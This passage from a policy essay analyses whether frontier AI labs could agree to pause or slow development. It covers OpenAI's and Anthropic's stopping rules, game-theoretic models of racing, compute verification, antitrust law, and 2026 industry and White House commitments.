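OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has a clearer stopping rule than Anthropic's policy. It sets two levels of dangerous capability. At the "High" level, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model. At the "Critical" level, it also needs them during development, and it is supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. For AI that improves itself, the Critical level means either a superhuman AI research scientist or a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A fivefold acceleration is far above the doubling that Anthropic uses, so OpenAI could reach Anthropic's threshold long before its own rule required it to stop.

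Anthropic once had a comparable rule. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped this commitment in February 2026. An executive said it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

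Anthropic now commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases but does not commit to it.

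OpenAI and Anthropic each decide for themselves whether to restart. At OpenAI, the internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leaders make the final decision, which a board committee can reverse. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern Anthropic, must also approve.

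Both OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules become weaker if a rival does not stop. OpenAI may lower its requirements when another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's promise to wait while it is ahead ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a competitor could end Anthropic's pause by catching up, even if nothing had become safer. Neither of Anthropic's commitments to delay applies if several labs reach the threshold together and one of them is careless, which is close to the case Patel put to Schulman.

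## Whether rival labs could agree and keep to it

Schulman's case for coordination has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A lab that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals.
2. Only a few organisations can afford the largest training runs.
3. Those few could therefore agree on limits.

Schulman doubted that the labs could keep to such an agreement for long, and his first premise suggests why. If a lab that slows down alone loses its position, every lab has a reason to want an agreement, but each may also have a reason to keep racing once the others have stopped.

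### When racing pays

Suppose two labs each decide whether to pause or race, without knowing what the other will do. If both pause, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 1. A lab that pauses while the other races gets 0. The table gives two possible payoffs for a lab that races while its rival pauses.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Lab races, if a lone lead is valuable | 4 | 1 |
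| Lab races, if a lone lead is dangerous | 2 | 1 |

Suppose two labs get 3 each if both pause and 1 each if both race, while a lab that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with less than 1. Each lab then does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although each would get more if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pause does not help, because a lab that trusts its rival's promise still gains by breaking its own.

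Racing while the rival pauses might be worth only 2, because a lab gains little by reaching AGI first without knowing how to control it. The best choice then depends on what the lab expects its rival to do. If the rival pauses with probability *p*, pausing is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so pausing is better when *p* is above one half. This game is a stag hunt, in which an agreement can hold without penalties if the labs trust each other enough.

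Schulman's first premise is true in both games, since a lab that pauses alone gets 0 in each. So Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause alone doesn't show which game the labs are playing. That depends on how a lab would behave if its rivals had really stopped, and no lab has yet faced that choice.

The labs may face different payoffs. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to slow. A pause preserves the leader's position, so it is worth less to a lab that is behind. If a trailing lab's payoff is only 1.5 from a joint pause and 2 from racing alone, it should race whatever the other lab does, even though it considers an unsafe lead just as dangerous as the leader does.

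### Few labs, but more than two

Schulman's second premise makes an agreement easier, but even a few labs may be too many. Suppose a lab has four rivals, all of which must pause for the agreement to work. If each is 90% likely to pause, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is 66% (0.9⁴). At 80% each, it is 41%. In the stag hunt, the chance that all four pause has to exceed one half, so each rival must be more than 84% likely to pause.

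The labs' decisions depend on one another. Each lab could promise to pause only if all the others do, and its doubts about the others would then matter much less, provided that it could see what they were doing. But if one lab resumed training, all the others would have a reason to resume too.

The number of labs could also grow, because training gets cheaper. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, algorithms become three times as efficient. After three such years, a lab could train an equally capable model with 1/27 of the computing power, which many more organisations could afford. With ten rivals instead of four, each 90% likely to pause, the chance that all of them do falls to 35%. If the pause also covered research on algorithms, costs would fall more slowly, since the frontier labs do much of this research. Even so, Schulman's premise supports a one-year pause much better than a ten-year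 one.

A long pause would also make a breakdown more dangerous. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, has since worked on a plan for the United States and China to slow AI development together. He warned in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that if such a deal collapsed after some years, the race would resume with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much computing power. If the deal broke down, he would therefore want the countries to destroy any data centres built since it was made. He and his co-authors give their plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening.

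### Chinese and open-weight developers

Chinese developers are some months behind the leading American labs, and many of them release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An agreement among American companies would not cover these developers. In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Amodei accepted that this limits how far democracies can slow down. If they slow by more than their lead, he wrote, Chinese projects "will pull ahead, creating significant national security risk", according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

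The limit is less strict for a slowdown than for a halt. Suppose the American lead is six months and Chinese developers continue at their present speed. The American labs would lose the lead in six months if they stopped completely, but in a year if they continued at half speed. Amodei similarly argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage.

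Kokotajlo thinks the lead would last even longer, because Chinese progress depends largely on American progress and would slow if American progress did. He suggests that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. His argument is a good reply to the claim that China would simply overtake the United States, but it depends on how much Chinese developers could do without new American work to learn from. They would have a strong incentive to try to advance without it.

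### Catching a lab that cheats

Suppose a lab that races alone gets 4 points a quarter, the labs face the same choice every quarter, and they all go back to racing once they catch a cheat. A lab that cheats gains 1 point a quarter until its rivals find out, because it gets 4 instead of the 3 it would get if every lab paused. After that it loses 2 points a quarter, because it gets 1 instead of 3. The lab comes out ahead only if its cheating stays hidden for more than two thirds of the quarters. Good detection can therefore sustain an agreement even in a prisoner's dilemma, unless a lab could gain a decisive lead before anyone noticed.

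The size of the equipment is the best reason to think detection is possible. Kokotajlo's team says that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare to one another. The team estimates that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. It also thinks a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up.

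But finding a data centre is easier than knowing what its chips are doing. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, so inspectors would need to tell these uses apart without seeing trade secrets or private conversations. In July 2026, Kokotajlo was still urging engineers to build and test devices for this. Better algorithms are harder to detect, because developing them can take much less computing power than a full training run.

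### Competition law

An agreement among rivals to hold back their products may also be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against the harm. But they usually treat agreements to fix prices or restrict output as illegal per se, without considering whether the agreement did any good.

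In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), the legal scholar Nicholas Felstead applied these rules to the four versions of Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme:

- If each lab decides for itself to pause, there is little legal risk, because there is no agreement.
- If the labs sign a contract to pause, the risk is considerable, because a court could treat the contract as a restriction of output.
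- If the labs all promise to obey the same auditor, one lab's failed test still limits what another can produce. But an independent auditor using objective tests would give them an arguable case for the rule of reason.
- If a law requires the labs to pause, they do not violate antitrust law by obeying it.

Of the four, Schulman's suggestion is closest to the contract, which is the riskiest. A firmer agreement between the labs would make a pause more likely to hold, but it would also increase the legal risk unless the government ordered the pause. Felstead thinks that even OpenAI's charter promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and assist it might become an illegal agreement if OpenAI carried it out.

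A pause might be illegal even under the rule of reason. One antitrust expert whose views appear in *AI & Antitrust*, published by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, doubted that courts could weigh safety benefits against harm to competition at all (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). The expert cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' defence that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

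Most of the experts opposed a special exemption for AI, partly because industries have often used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. But many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies, such as a letter from the Justice Department saying whether it would challenge a particular plan. The lawyer Evan Miller likewise argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. He is probably right about shared testing, but a joint limit on development is much closer to a restriction of output. A letter from the Justice Department would not remove the legal risk, because states and private plaintiffs can also sue.

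### Seoul and "Pacing the Frontier"

Six days after the interview came out, 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and a Chinese developer, Zhipu AI. Each promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. The promises were voluntary, no outside body could enforce them, and each company set its own thresholds.

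The Seoul commitments were separate promises rather than a coordinated pause, since they did not require any company to stop because of a danger in another company's model. No company is publicly known to have stopped developing a model because of them. Several signatories have since weakened their pledges to pause.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They accepted Schulman's first premise almost as he had put it, writing that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

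The statement binds nobody and contains nothing anyone could check. The signatories wanted the option of slowing down later, so they did not commit their companies to slow down now. Schulman signed because he thought the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. This is valuable in a stag hunt, where each lab will pause only if it expects its rivals to pause.

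Schulman's 2024 suggestion was a response to an AGI that had already arrived. His wish for labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily goes further. Designing them beforehand is a clear improvement, since labs could hardly invent a way to check on one another while racing.

### The calls to slow down in September 2026

In September an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire public warning about AI. Soon afterwards Amodei published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", and the leaders of three rival labs endorsed it within nine hours. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

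*Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describe the three steps of Amodei's plan:

1. Frontier labs give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, so that they can monitor safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress, with help from their governments.
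3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons would be the easiest to reach. Testing models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still.

Only the first step produced a commitment. Anthropic said it would let evaluators in regardless of what its rivals did, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. The evaluators would monitor safety practices, but they would have no agreed speed to enforce because the leaders had endorsed a slower pace without saying how slow. Altman also said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. The delay may relieve some commercial pressure, but it does not limit what OpenAI trains.

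Legal action followed within a week. Amodei had written that the labs would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety discussions. Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow improvements to competing products. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs built their case almost entirely from public statements and press reports, and treated the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk. They did not claim that the safety concerns were fake. Endorsing the same essay is weak evidence of an agreement on output, but the suit gives the companies a reason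 to be less open with one another.

President Trump objected to a slowdown, and his administration did not want the United States to lose its edge over China. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know the calls for a slowdown were an election stunt or a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the industry. But refusing wouldn't prove this, since a company may sincerely want everyone to slow down and still be unwilling to do it alone.

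### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to the text quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*.

Each company promised internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also promised to stop its models from hacking other systems, and to empower an internal team to make sure the controls work. The accord also covers audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). It is voluntary and has little legal force, as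 reflected in the headline of Duball's report for the privacy association IAPP, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

The accord might make individual models safer, especially if the auditors are independent and publish what they find. But Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Since each company is responsible only for itself, the accord carries less antitrust risk than a joint limit would, but it does nothing to ease the pressure on companies to race each other.

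AI companies were still seeking permission for a joint slowdown after they had signed. They asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, but the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", or shutting out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), who are critics of the companies' power, called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

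By early December, no lab had announced that it was slowing down under a common limit. Anthropic, whose chief executive had started the September calls, had released new models since then, and METR's estimate for October suggests that the company was improving its models faster than before.
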